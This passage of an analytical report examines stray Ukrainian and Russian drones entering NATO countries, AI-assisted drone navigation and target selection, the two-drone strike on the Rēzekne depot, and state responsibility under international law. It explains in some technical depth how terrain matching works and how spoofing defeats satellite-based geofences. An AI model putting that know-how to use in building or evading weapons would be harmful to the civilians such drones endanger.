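The risk also varies too much between incidents for an average to mean much. Most of the 150 incidents involved a drone that flew over fields or crashed in one, and most were in Moldova, which belongs to no military alliance. A drone that hits a crowded building in a NATO country poses a different risk. Przewodów and Galați are the two clear cases since 2022 in which a stray weapon killed or injured people in a NATO country. With only two calm outcomes, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 78 per cent, which is too high to be of much use.

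A calm year with mostly unarmed drones is weak evidence about a year with armed drones and a more suspicious Polish government. Russia is arming more of its decoys, and NATO pilots now fire at drones they would once have followed. Tusk told parliament in September 2025 that Poland was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War, though he also said he had "no reason to believe we're on the brink of ..." (MCAC's *Poland downs Russian drones in first time a NATO member has fired*).

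Breaking the risk into steps is more useful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 crossing in 200 kills somebody, 1 fatal crossing in 20 leads to a strike on Russian territory, and 1 such strike in 4 leads to sustained fighting. The risk of sustained fighting is then 1 in 16,000 per crossing. If a drone killed 50 people and the chance of a strike on Russia rose to 1 in 2, the risk from that crossing would be 1 in 8.

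Nobody knows the real numbers, but governments can act on each step. They can reduce the first by keeping armed drones away from homes. In July 2026, Țoiu said Romania and Ukraine were discussing a protocol under which Ukraine would warn Romania when it lost control of a drone and would program its drones to explode before entering Romania (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania in talks with Ukraine to prevent further drone-related incidents*). The protocol would not cover Russian drones, which account for most of Romania's cases.

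## What changes when drones navigate and choose targets themselves?

Romania and Ukraine have discussed programming Ukrainian drones to explode before they enter Romania, which can work only if a drone's computer calculates its position correctly. By late 2026, Russia and Ukraine were both fitting long-range drones with cameras and small computers that can determine the drone's position without satellites. Some of these computers can also select targets.

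People use the label "AI drone" for three functions that pose very different risks to a third country. Image navigation locates a drone by comparing the ground below it with stored pictures. Target holding keeps a drone flying toward an object that a person chose. Target selection searches for any object of a certain class, such as oil tanks, and attacks one without a person choosing it.

### Finding the way by camera

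Image navigation is an old method. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version called DSMAC in the 1980s, according to the Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons. Before launch, the crew loads pictures of places along the route, each tied to coordinates. During the flight a camera photographs the ground. The computer slides the new picture across the stored one and scores how well the two agree at each position. A common score is the normalised correlation:

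*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*bᵢ* − *b̄*) ÷ √(Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² × Σ(*bᵢ* − *b̄*)²)

Here *aᵢ* is the brightness of one pixel in the camera's picture, *bᵢ* is the brightness of the stored pixel beneath it, and *ā* and *b̄* are the averages. A perfect match scores 1 and unrelated pictures score about 0. Because the formula subtracts the averages, a picture taken under cloud can still match one taken in sunshine. The position with the highest score is the drone's location if no other position scores nearly as high.

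The matching hardware has become cheaper. The matching unit on Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kg and uses an Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s. Molfar says that a computer the size of a credit card can now do the same job.

Russia's version for drones is called Susanin. According to *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia’s Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), it corrects the drone's position at planned checkpoints. If it can't get a reliable match at one, the drone flies on to the next by inertial navigation.

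The farther apart the checkpoints are, the farther a drone can drift between them. If they are 50 km apart and the drone's heading could be wrong by 5 degrees either way, the drone may be 4.4 km off course when it reaches a checkpoint, so its computer has to search a strip almost 9 km wide. If fog hides that checkpoint, the possible error doubles by the next one. The computer then has to search more ground, which contains more places it could mistake for the checkpoint.

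Radio jamming can't block a camera fix, but electronic warfare may still affect other parts of the drone. NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* quotes Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov as saying, "A drone flying according to terrain imagery is not affected by electronic warfare." However, the upgraded Geran-4 combines Susanin with satellite and inertial navigation, and the satellite position helps narrow the area that the computer searches. If a spoofer shifts that position by 50 km, the computer may search the wrong place. It will probably find no match there and fall back on inertial navigation, but it could also mistake similar terrain for a match.

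Weather and darkness are bigger problems. According to Kryzhanivska, fog, heavy rain, haze and night sharply reduce Susanin's effectiveness. It is nearly useless over water, snowfields and steppe, and floods, felled forest or new buildings can make its stored pictures outdated. Ukraine's flights to the Gulf of Finland face many of these conditions. The drones that reached Auvere and Tartu County arrived before dawn, and Finnish border guards found another on lake ice. Image navigation should therefore prevent more strays on clear summer days than on winter nights.

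At night, a drone's camera may still be able to match lit roads to a map, and Beskrestnov warned in October that Ukraine might have to "revisit the question of light masking", starting with roads and highways. *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) also reports that Russia is studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field. Rocks make that field slightly stronger in some places than in others, so a drone with a good magnetic map could use it to navigate in the dark or over the sea.

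Experts quoted in BB.LV's *Experts explained how Russia redirects Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states* (2026) named autonomous navigation as one remedy for Russian interference with Ukrainian drones. If it works, the Baltic states and Finland will benefit as much as Ukraine.

### Holding a target and selecting one

In target holding, an operator watching the drone's video marks an object, and the software stores its appearance, finds it in each new frame and steers to keep it in the middle. The drone can then finish its attack even if jamming cuts the video link over the last kilometre. The software can lose the object behind smoke or switch to a similar one beside it. Such errors are usually small, because the software first searches where the object was a fraction of a second earlier.

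A crew can also choose the target before launch by storing a picture of one refinery in the drone. A drone that strayed into Latvia with only that picture should find no match, and would come down where its route ended or its fuel ran out.

A drone can select targets without a picture of a particular place. Engineers train a neural network on many labelled images until it gives high scores to, say, propane tanks and low scores to everything else. During the flight, the network scores each object in view, and the drone attacks one that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the drone fly past more real targets.

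A Russian drone of this kind killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, says that operators directed the drone, a Molniya, towards a particular petrol station. Its software, which had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks, chose a target on the final stretch of the flight. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded. Better recognition might not have prevented the deaths, because the software may have recognised the tanks correctly.

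Drones can also select targets by their radar transmissions instead of by images. Russia has begun fitting some Geran-2s with passive radar seekers, which let them detect and attack air-defence radars, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026).

### Which weapons had what by late 2026

Russia used image navigation on small front-line drones, including the Molniya, V2U and Lancet, before putting it on Gerans, NV reports. By June 2025, Ukrainian intelligence was also saying the V2U could search for and select targets itself, according to *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

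Autonomy then spread to long-range weapons. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, published details of the Susanin navigation module on 5 October 2026. Another module, MOKH, began appearing in Geran wreckage in late summer, according to Militarnyi's *New MOKH Module for Autonomous Navigation Appears in Geran Drones* (2026). The strongest claim about target selection on a long-range Russian drone comes from Ukrainian Major General Klochkov. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports his claim that a Shahed called the MS001 has object recognition and a thermal camera.

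Much less is public about Ukraine's drones. Defense Magazine's *From Frontline to Urals* says that the AN-196 uses machine vision on its final approach. Euromaidan Press' *A $50k Ukrainian drone just hit a refinery 2,500 km inside Russia* (2026) calls the guidance of the extended-range FP-1 a "mystery". The fullest official description comes from a Ukrainian ministry, cited in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Operators control each drone until it reaches a designated target grid, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. When satellite navigation is unreliable, the drones use cameras to follow roads, rivers and other features.

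| Weapon | Image navigation | Target holding | Target selection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-4, upgraded | yes | the Seeker version has a tracker | not established | NV; Kryzhanivska |
| Geran-5 K5-K | yes | has a tracker | not established | Kryzhanivska |
| Geran-2 with radar seeker | not established | not established | yes, by radar signal | ArmyInform |
| Shahed MS001 | not established | not established | claimed by a Ukrainian general | Tom's Hardware |
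| S-71 Monokhrom missile | not established | not established | possible | ArmyInform |
| AN-196 | not established | machine vision on final approach | not established | Defense Magazine |
| Other Ukrainian long-range drones, models not named | yes | unclear | some onboard targeting inside a set grid | Euromaidan Press |

The gaps in the table reflect secrecy as much as technology. Ukraine collects Russian wreckage and publishes what it finds, but has good reasons to hide how its own drones work. This is a problem for the Baltic states, because most of the drones that stray there are Ukrainian.

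A powerful computer in the wreckage doesn't prove that a weapon chose its own targets. HUR found an Nvidia Jetson in the Monokhrom missile and said only that it "may indicate" the use of artificial intelligence, since the same board can also run navigation or target holding. The evidence from Russian drones with Jetson boards was stronger because researchers could read code listing the classes of object to attack.

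Molfar argues that no technical barrier separates drones that suggest targets to an operator from drones that attack on their own, because the same hardware can do both. If that's right, a software update could change what a drone does without changing anything an examiner could see from the outside.

### Two drones at Rēzekne

The strike on the oil depot in Rēzekne, Latvia, is the best-known case in which a stray drone may have chosen its own target. Early on 7 May 2026, several drones flew into eastern Latvia from Russia. Military radar detected them and French jets took off, but nobody fired because the armed forces couldn't be sure civilians would be safe. Residents said a phone warning arrived about an hour after they heard drones overhead, according to a Latvian public media account reproduced in EPP Group's *More drones crash in Latvia on the morning of May 7*.

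The depot is about 40 km from the border, in a city of some 30,000 people. The strike hurt nobody. Höller reported that it damaged four empty tanks and left about 30 square metres smouldering.

Officials at first thought one drone had hit the depot and another had come down elsewhere, probably near Viļāni to the west. The Latvian Ministry of Defence said in *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* that the search for the second crash site would continue the next day. That day, police announced that both drones had struck the depot, according to BB.LV's *The second drone has been found* (2026).

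Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for autonomous systems, suggested on 7 May that the drone had been searching for a target. He said that long-range drones look for pre-programmed targets and that the tanks were "visually similar to targets on Russian territory". He later pointed out that both drones had hit the same spot. European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026) describes his account as one possible explanation that has not been officially confirmed.

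Schifrin and Kopelev reported for the American broadcaster PBS on 21 May that some European officials had wondered whether the drones were autonomous and had chosen the wrong targets themselves. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, replied that examiners had found that the two drones they looked at were not of that type. She said any further information was classified. She presumably meant the Rēzekne drones, although she didn't name them.

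Anyone who accepts her answer still has to explain why two lost drones hit the same depot. Chance alone is a poor explanation. If a drone comes down at random in an area of 1,000 km², and the tanks cover one hectare, its chance of hitting them is 1 in 100,000. The chance that two drones falling independently both hit them is 1 in 10 billion.

Spoofing could explain why both drones hit the same place, if they had the same target and the same error in their measured positions. But it would still be a coincidence that an oil depot stood there, and if the target was Ust-Luga, the error would have to be enormous, about 350 km. Ukraine's claim of deliberate diversion might suggest that a spoofer steered the drones to the depot on purpose, but hitting a chosen site that way is very difficult.

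A captured drone relaunched with the depot's coordinates in its memory would easily hit the depot. On the day of the strike, Latvian officials didn't rule out that the drones were captured Ukrainian ones. Three days later, Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that Ukraine had sent the drones, which makes a relaunch much less likely.

If we consider only where the drones hit, recognition software is the best explanation. Braže's answer rests on an examination of the wreckage, which is normally much better evidence than an inference from the impact point, but outsiders can't check it. Her statement and Kairišs's could both be right if the drones carried a stored picture of a particular Russian tank farm, rather than selecting from a class of targets, and the matching software accepted Latvian tanks that looked similar. No public evidence confirms this.

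The cause of the diversion is also less certain than many accounts suggest. The Wilson Center's *The Drone Revolution* says the drones were "spoofed", "presumably" by Russian forces. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic warfare but published no flight data.

Latvia's State Security Service took over the criminal case, and the police asked residents to hand over videos of the drones and not to post them. The armed forces also investigated their own response. According to LA.LV's *Pārbaude par dronu incidentiem, kas “gāza valdību”, noslēgusies*, that inquiry looked mainly at communications and procedures, found some shortcomings and led to no disciplinary action. Its final report is classified too. The public therefore knows how many drones hit the depot, whose they were and what they damaged, but not what the drones' computers were doing.

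### Why a correct match can be the bigger danger

Suppose a drone's camera records 200 objects that aren't oil tanks, and the software has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a tank. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If engineers cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent, the chance of a false match falls to about 18 per cent.

The calculation treats the errors as independent, but they often aren't. Software that mistakes one round grain silo for an oil tank will probably do the same with the next. A route over farmland with many silos could therefore produce far more errors than average, and a route over forest far fewer. Requiring a match in several frames helps less than it would if the errors were independent, because frames taken a tenth of a second apart look nearly the same.

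At Rēzekne, however, the drones hit real oil tanks in the wrong country, so software that identified them as oil tanks would have been correct. Even flawless recognition software can't prevent such a strike, because a tank's shape doesn't show who owns it. As Kairišs put it, a lost drone doesn't distinguish a forest on the Russian side of the border from one on the Latvian side.

Target selection also lets a stray drone threaten much more ground. A drone that falls at random endangers mainly the area within perhaps 50 metres of its crash site, less than 0.01 km². If its camera can recognise oil tanks in a strip 2 km wide, it searches 200 km² during a 100 km flight. Most of that land is fields and forest, but the drone is more likely to hit an oil tank there than if it fell at random.

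Molfar observes that even a 25 per cent error rate wouldn't matter much to an army that launches enough cheap weapons. Those errors would matter much more to a neighbouring country.

Image navigation should reduce the number of drones that stray, but target selection makes each drone that still strays more likely to hit something valuable. A designer could limit this risk by letting the drone search for targets only after image navigation has confirmed that it is in the right area. More attacks would then fail at night and in fog, when the camera can't confirm the drone's location.

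### Geofences, timers and self-destruction

A geofence is a boundary stored in a drone's software as a list of coordinates. The autopilot repeatedly checks whether the drone's computed position is inside the boundary. If it isn't, the drone can turn back, disarm its warhead or destroy itself.

Spoofing defeats a geofence that relies on satellite positions, because the false signal that sends the drone over the border also makes the software place it on the correct side. Suppose a drone is flying north through Russia, 10 km east of the Latvian border, when a false signal shifts its computed position 20 km to the east. The autopilot steers west to correct the apparent error, which takes the drone 10 km into Latvia. Its computed position is now back on the route, 10 km inside Russia, so the geofence does not trigger.

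A false signal can also set off a geofence in the wrong place. If a Russian transmitter broadcast a position inside Latvia, every drone that accepted it might destroy itself over Russia. Russia could then stop an attack easily, which gives Ukraine a good reason to avoid geofences that rely on satellite navigation.

A geofence based on inertial navigation is safe from spoofing, but it needs a wide margin for drift. Ust-Luga is roughly 30 km from Estonia. A drone that has flown 350 km without a position fix could be 30 km to either side of its route if its heading is off by 5 degrees. A margin wide enough to protect Estonia would therefore disarm the drone as it reached the port.

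The same weakness affects any limit on where a drone may attack, such as the Ukrainian ministry's target grid. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that also chose its own target but relied on a map drawn by people. A map or grid is useful only while the drone's computed position is correct. If spoofing makes a drone over another country compute a position inside the grid, its software may start looking for targets there.

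A timer can disarm a drone's warhead without position data. If a flight should take five hours, the crew can set the warhead to disarm after five hours and twenty minutes. At 180 km/h, a drone that misses its target then flies at most 60 km further with a live warhead. But a drone that goes astray after two hours could still cross a border with more than three hours left on the timer. The timer also needs its own clock, because false satellite signals can carry a false date. BB.LV quotes an expert who says that a sudden jump of ten years can make a drone malfunction, restart or lose control.

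Self-destruction moves the danger without always reducing it. A drone that explodes over a forest can't hit the town beyond, but if it explodes over the town, it could hurt people it would otherwise have flown past. Self-destruction also destroys evidence, as the explosion at Auvere did. If drones instead disarmed their warheads and crashed, investigators would have much more to examine, but Russian engineers would also have more to examine when drones fell in Russia. Ukraine might therefore prefer a drone that disarms near NATO countries and destroys itself elsewhere, which again requires a reliable estimate of the drone's position.

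### What an autonomous drone leaves behind

An autonomous drone may have no radio link, in which case investigators can't intercept commands or trace them to an operator. But its memory can contain much more evidence than a simpler drone's. The Insider reports that Ukrainian researchers found unencrypted terrain images and lists of target classes on modules from Russian drones.

Stored pictures could be excellent evidence of intent. If a Russian drone that crashed in Lithuania carried checkpoint pictures of places around Kaunas, it would be very hard to call the flight an accident. If all its checkpoints were in Ukraine, it had probably gone astray.

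A general map would be much weaker evidence. At a resolution of 5 metres and one byte per pixel, an image of one square kilometre takes up 40,000 bytes, so all of Latvia would need about 2.6 gigabytes, which fits easily on a cheap memory card. Beskrestnov says that ordinary Google images are good enough for basic orientation. A cautious crew might load maps of several neighbouring countries so that a lost drone could find its way back, and an examiner could mistake those maps for evidence of a plan to attack those countries.

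The camera could also help explain why a drone crossed a border. Recorded pictures of the ground would show the drone's true path even while its receiver was computing a false one. Investigators could compare the two paths to see when spoofing began and how far it shifted the drone. Investigators in Tartu County lacked this information.

Such data would also help them tell apart the possible reasons for a wrong turn.

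| Reason for the turn | What the memory might show |
|---|---|
| An order | a stored waypoint at that place, or a command received in flight |
| Deception | a satellite position that separates from the camera and inertial positions |
| Software error | a high match score for the wrong place or object just before the turn |

With a copy of the software and the recorded pictures, engineers could replay the flight and see whether the drone made the same turn again. Ukraine could offer this to a friendly government without publishing anything, though Russia would be unlikely to do so.

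The evidence has to survive the crash, however, and a one-way drone does not need to save its pictures. Now that Ukraine has publicly described what it read on Russian modules, Russia has a reason to encrypt future ones.

Governments can also use a new excuse, that the software made a mistake. This is as easy to claim as enemy jamming, and harder to disprove without access to the software. It can be true even if the crew knew that such mistakes were likely.

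Some new drones are no harder to trace than older ones. The Geran-5 K5-K has a mesh modem, which passes data between drones and ground repeaters. Beskrestnov thinks Russia may have hidden such repeaters in Kyiv to steer drones in real time. Investigators could detect this kind of radio link. If an operator was watching live video as a drone crossed into Romania, Moscow would also find it harder to claim that nobody knew about the crossing.

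### Less time to decide

Autonomous drones make a precise hit weaker evidence of a deliberate attack. Suppose a drone sent on purpose has an 80 per cent chance of hitting something valuable, while an ordinary stray has a 1 per cent chance. A hit on an oil depot then multiplies the odds of intent by 80. If strays with recognition software hit something valuable 20 per cent of the time, the same hit multiplies the odds by only 4. A government that still assumed strays rarely hit anything valuable could mistake a lost drone for an attack.

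The Geran-2 with a radar seeker is more worrying. If one strayed into Romania with its seeker working, it might fly at an air-defence radar there. Air wars often begin with attacks on radars, so commanders would have good reason to fear that more attacks would follow. No such strike on a NATO country is publicly known.

Faster drones leave less time to judge an incursion. The Geran-5 K5-K cruises at more than 450 km/h, according to Kryzhanivska. If a radar first detects a low-flying drone 48 km away, a propeller drone flying at 180 km/h takes 16 minutes to reach the radar, but a K5-K takes just over 6. If the radar is 40 km inside the border, the K5-K crosses the border about a minute after it is detected. That is too little time for a minister to take a useful part in the decision, so governments will be tempted to leave more of it to software.

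Automation could make interceptions safer. Software can compare a radar track with thousands of earlier ones in a moment, and an interceptor that launches sooner may reach the drone over fields instead of houses. But people have died when air-defence crews relied on automatic classifications under pressure. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

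Interceptor drones can also stray. A Latvian interceptor could cross into Russia while chasing its target, or because Russian jamming near the border made it lose its position. Moscow would then have to decide whether a NATO military drone had entered its airspace deliberately, with much the same evidence problems that Riga has now.

RAND, an American research organisation, explored some of these risks in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020), a study built around a wargame about a crisis in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous weapons. Players changed how much autonomy their weapons had to signal resolve, and the speed of those weapons led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues also thought that machines would be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wanted to calm things down. A single game about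 imagined technology can show how such an escalation could happen, but not how likely it is.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task, with advice from a person or an algorithm. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust the algorithm too much, and those who knew the most were less likely to. The participants were members of the public, and trained air-defence crews might do better. Still, the result suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more confident in the systems they supervise without making them better at spotting mistakes.

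Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI warned in 2025, according to Molfar, that when software proposes targets faster, an operator has less time to check each one. The operator may still press the button but end up approving whatever the software suggests. The UN's disarmament research institute separately found that human control also depends on training, the design of the display and the time available. Requiring a human to approve every shot therefore does little to guarantee control if the operator has only a few seconds to decide.

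Europe has little experience so far with automatic fire at stray drones. In the best-documented shootdowns of 2026, a pilot fired, often after looking at the drone. This slowed the response and sometimes let a drone escape, but it also gave people time to notice a town below or a light aircraft that had been mistaken for a drone on radar.

Attack drones without a radio link would also complicate a ceasefire, because nobody can call them back. The refinery that the FP-1 hit was 2,500 km away, a flight of almost 14 hours at 180 km/h. If Kyiv and Moscow agreed on a ceasefire at noon, drones launched that morning could still be flying towards their targets at midnight. A stray among them might hit a third country hours after the fighting was due to stop, and Kyiv and Moscow would each have to decide whether the other had violated the ceasefire.

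## Who is held responsible for the damage?

When a stray drone damages a power station or a flat, the country it hit can demand payment from another state only if that state broke international law. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 59 articles on state responsibility. Courts and governments treat most of the articles as binding custom, although they aren't a treaty.

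A state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is simple for armed forces because they are an organ of the state, so what soldiers do on duty counts as the state's conduct even if they exceed their orders. If a Ukrainian crew launches a drone and a Russian crew jams it, the launch is Ukraine's act and the jamming is Russia's.

The responsible state must make full reparation for the injury. It may have to restore what was there before, pay compensation, or give satisfaction, the legal term for remedies such as a formal apology. If a drone burned down a warehouse, the state would owe the cost of rebuilding and probably the lost rent. The claim belongs to the injured country's government, so the warehouse's owner depends on that government to pursue it.

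A claimant has to prove intent only if the rule requires it, and the rule on airspace doesn't. But a state that has breached a rule can avoid responsibility if it has one of a few recognised excuses.

### Force majeure

The most obvious excuse for a stray drone is force majeure. Article 23 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) defines this as an "irresistible force" or an "unforeseen event" that is beyond a state's control and makes it materially impossible to meet the obligation. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of bad weather that drives a state's aircraft into another country. A state can't plead force majeure if its own conduct caused the situation, alone or with other factors, or if it assumed the risk.

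Suppose Ukraine launches a drone at Ust-Luga, Russian spoofing shifts the drone's computed position, and it flies into Estonia and destroys a barn. Ukraine would say that its crew had no radio link and could do nothing once the drone began using the false signal. That fairly describes an irresistible force. Ukraine would find it much harder to call the event unforeseen, at least after the crossings of March 2026, but the article requires only an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, not both.

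Ukraine could not keep the drone out of Estonia once the spoofing had begun, but before launch it could easily have done so by choosing another target or a route further east. Whether this counts as impossibility therefore depends on which moment is considered. Under the commentary, force majeure does not apply when an obligation has merely become harder to meet, which favours Estonia if a safer route existed.

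The exception for a state's own conduct is narrow. According to the commentary, a state can still plead force majeure if it contributed to the event unwittingly and in good faith, and its contribution did not make the event any less unforeseen. Ukraine could have made this argument about the drone that reached Tartu County in August 2025. The argument would be less convincing for a drone in May 2026, and weaker still after Estonia's defence minister had asked Kyiv to keep its drones away from NATO territory.

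Assumption of risk probably does not defeat Ukraine's case, even though Ukraine knew about the jamming when it launched. The commentary requires a state to accept the risk unequivocally, and towards the state to which it owes the obligation. A promise to pay Estonia for damage from any stray drone would meet that test, but flying near the border probably would not.

Russia is in a worse position. Schmitt and Klonowska conclude that it can't plead force majeure, because its electronic warfare contributed to the crossings. They also reject necessity, which excuses a state for breaking a rule when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. A state can't rely on necessity if it helped create the peril, as Russia did by invading Ukraine.

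Ukraine's right of self-defence doesn't settle who is responsible either. It excuses what Ukraine does to Russia, but the Commission deliberately left open how far it excuses harm to other countries. Even if Ukraine's plea of force majeure succeeded, Estonia might still receive compensation for the barn, because Article 27 leaves open whether a state with such an excuse must compensate for material loss.

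### What a claimant would have to prove against Russia

A crew that only jams drones can expect some to drift but can't predict which way. If it instead spoofs them with a steady offset and knows their general route, it can work out which side of the border they will end up on.

This difference matters much less for a breach of sovereignty than under rules that depend on what Russia foresaw or intended. Schmitt and Klonowska argue that Russia is responsible for the breach in both cases if its interference was a significant part of the causal chain. They would say the same if a jammed drone's software then mistook a Latvian oil terminal for a Russian one.

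| What to prove | If Russia jammed the drone | If Russia spoofed the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on board | the receiver lost the satellites and the drone drifted | the receiver computed a false position and the autopilot followed it |
| Attribution | a Russian unit ran the jammer | a Russian unit sent the false signal |
| Causation | with satellite fixes, the drone would have stayed out | the false shift matches the size and direction of the error |
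| Foresight | earlier drones had crossed after jamming in the same area | the chosen offset pushes drones towards the border |
| Intent | an order showing that the crew wanted drones to cross | such an order, or a signal adjusted to follow one drone over the border |

To show a breach of sovereignty, Estonia would need to prove the effect on board the drone, attribute it to a state, and establish causation. Whether that state foresaw the outcome is relevant to neutrality, and whether it foresaw or intended the outcome may be relevant to the ban on the use of force.

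A court might accept circumstantial evidence. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 men died. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state controls the territory where the direct evidence lies. The court inferred that Albania must have known about the mines, found it responsible for failing to warn the ships, and ordered it to pay the full damages.

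A Baltic government could use the same reasoning about Russian jammer logs. Measurements of interference, the time of a Ukrainian attack and a radar track bending away from Ust-Luga would together make a respectable case. But the court required inferences that left no room for reasonable doubt, and a failed compass or a damaged wing could often explain the track too. The Tartu County investigators had good evidence of the drone's origin but couldn't say whose actions had brought it to Estonia.

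The ruling in the Corfu Channel case that Albania should have warned ships about mines in its waters might be more useful here than the court's ruling on evidence. Russia knows when it is transmitting electronic warfare signals near a border, and could warn its neighbours without revealing how its equipment works.

### Ukraine, Russia, both or neither

The case against Ukraine is the simplest to prove. Its forces launched armed drones on routes near a border, and the drones crossed it without the other country's consent. The case doesn't depend on intent, and Ukraine has admitted that several of the drones were its own.

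The case against Russia is that the drone would have flown to a Russian port if Russian troops had not interfered with it. Schmitt and Klonowska argue that it makes no legal difference that the drone was Ukrainian, because Russia is being held responsible for its own transmission. This case is stronger if the troops sent a false signal than if they only jammed the drone, and it fails if the drone went astray because of a fault.

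Both states can be responsible for the same damage. If the barn cost €200,000, Estonia could claim the whole sum from either of them, though it couldn't collect twice. In the Corfu Channel case, the court ordered Albania to pay in full even though it did not find that Albania had laid the mines. This rule would help a Baltic state legally, but using it would be awkward because Ukraine is the only one of the two that might pay.

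It's also possible that neither state is held responsible. Ukraine might successfully plead force majeure while Estonia fails to prove what Russia did. Or, as at Auvere, investigators may be unable to establish whose drone it was, so the claim fails at the first step.

A claimant bears the burden of proving attribution and breach, but a state that pleads an excuse has to prove it. If a drone is known to be Ukrainian and nobody can show why it crossed the border, Russia avoids responsibility and Ukraine has no defence. Ukraine is therefore responsible by default, although it is the country that Baltic governments least want to blame.

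No court is likely to rule on who is responsible for the damage. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form, and Russia has given no general acceptance. A government could instead take countermeasures against Russia, but it would be acting on its own judgement of the evidence.

### The Baltic governments' political answer

Baltic governments mostly blame Russia. After the March crossings, OSW noted that they stress Russia's responsibility as the aggressor rather than that of Ukraine, which is defending itself. After the Rēzekne strike, Latvia's foreign ministry summoned the Russian chargé d'affaires and delivered a formal protest. In June, Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, went further and told the Financial Times that stray Ukrainian drones were acceptable in exchange for destroying Russian refineries and military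 bases, BlackSeaNews reported.

NATO had given much the same answer in 2022, after a Ukrainian missile killed two men in Przewodów. Jens Stoltenberg said that "this is not Ukraine's fault" and that Russia was responsible, as Van Benthem and Schmitt recall. Prime Minister Donald Tusk made the same argument about a NATO missile in September 2025, when he said that Russia was responsible for the damage to a house in Wyryki.

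Under international law, an aggressor isn't automatically liable for every later event that would not have happened without its war, because the damage must not be too remote. But there is a precedent for very broad liability. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council held Iraq liable for direct losses to foreign governments, companies and people. The commission that handled the claims included losses from military operations by either side, and it paid out about $52 billion from Iraq's oil revenue.

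A similar commission for Russia's war could make Russia pay for damage done by a Ukrainian drone in Latvia without proof that the drone had been spoofed. The Security Council can't set one up, because Russia has a veto. The Council of Europe has a register of damage caused by Russia's invasion, but it covers only losses in Ukraine, so a family in Galați, Romania, can't use it.

Tsahkna's remark could also be read as a waiver, which would end the state's claim, and Russia could try to present it as consent to the flights. Neither argument is strong, because a waiver has to be clear and tolerating a risk isn't the same as permitting drones to cross. Still, a government that wants to keep a claim open would do better to say that it isn't pursuing one for now.

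### Two Soviet precedents

On 28 December 1984 an unarmed target missile from a Soviet naval exercise in the Barents Sea crossed northern Norway and disappeared near Lake Inari in Finland. The Soviet ambassador in Helsinki called it a target drone. Norway made the flight public on 2 January. According to Time, Norway sent a protest note, but its defence chief asked the press not to "dramatize" the story and saw no sign that Moscow had been testing Norwegian defences.

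Moscow said nothing at first. Within days of Norway's announcement, before anyone had found the drone, the Soviet ambassadors in Helsinki and Oslo acknowledged that it was Soviet and could have strayed during target practice. The ambassador in Helsinki, Vladimir Sobolev, expressed regret, according to Finland 100's *Important dates*.

After a Soviet missile strayed into Lake Inari, Finland, a reindeer herder found the first piece, some plastic on the ice, in late January. A helicopter later lifted the main frame and engine from the lake. Finnish officials dated the missile to 1971–72, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reported. Finland agreed to return the wreck but asked Moscow to pay for recovering it, according to Papers Past's *Cable briefs*. Moscow paid for the search, according to Torikka's *The story about how a Soviet missile strayed into Lake Inari, Finland* (2019).

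In the second case, on 4 July 1989, the pilot of a Soviet MiG-23 fighter lost engine power after taking off near Kołobrzeg in Poland and ejected. But the engine kept running, and the empty jet flew about 900 km on autopilot before it ran out of fuel and crashed into a house in south-western Belgium, killing a 19-year-old man.

The next day the Soviet ambassador expressed his country's deep regret and promised to pay "all material and even moral damages", Belgium's foreign minister, Mark Eyskens, told reporters (Deseret News). Eyskens let Soviet officials recover the aircraft, but protested about the incursion and Moscow's failure to warn anyone during the flight, which lasted more than an hour. Mikhail Gorbachev also expressed regret, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989). The Soviet Union eventually paid the equivalent of about €540,000.

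These cases show that a hostile power can admit that a stray aircraft is its own and pay for the damage within normal diplomatic relations. But they were unusually easy cases, because nobody doubted whose aircraft they were, no other state had interfered with them, and Moscow had good political reasons to be gracious, with arms talks with Washington due to open in January 1985. The Soviet Union had been much less forthcoming in 1981, when one of its submarines was found near a Swedish naval base.

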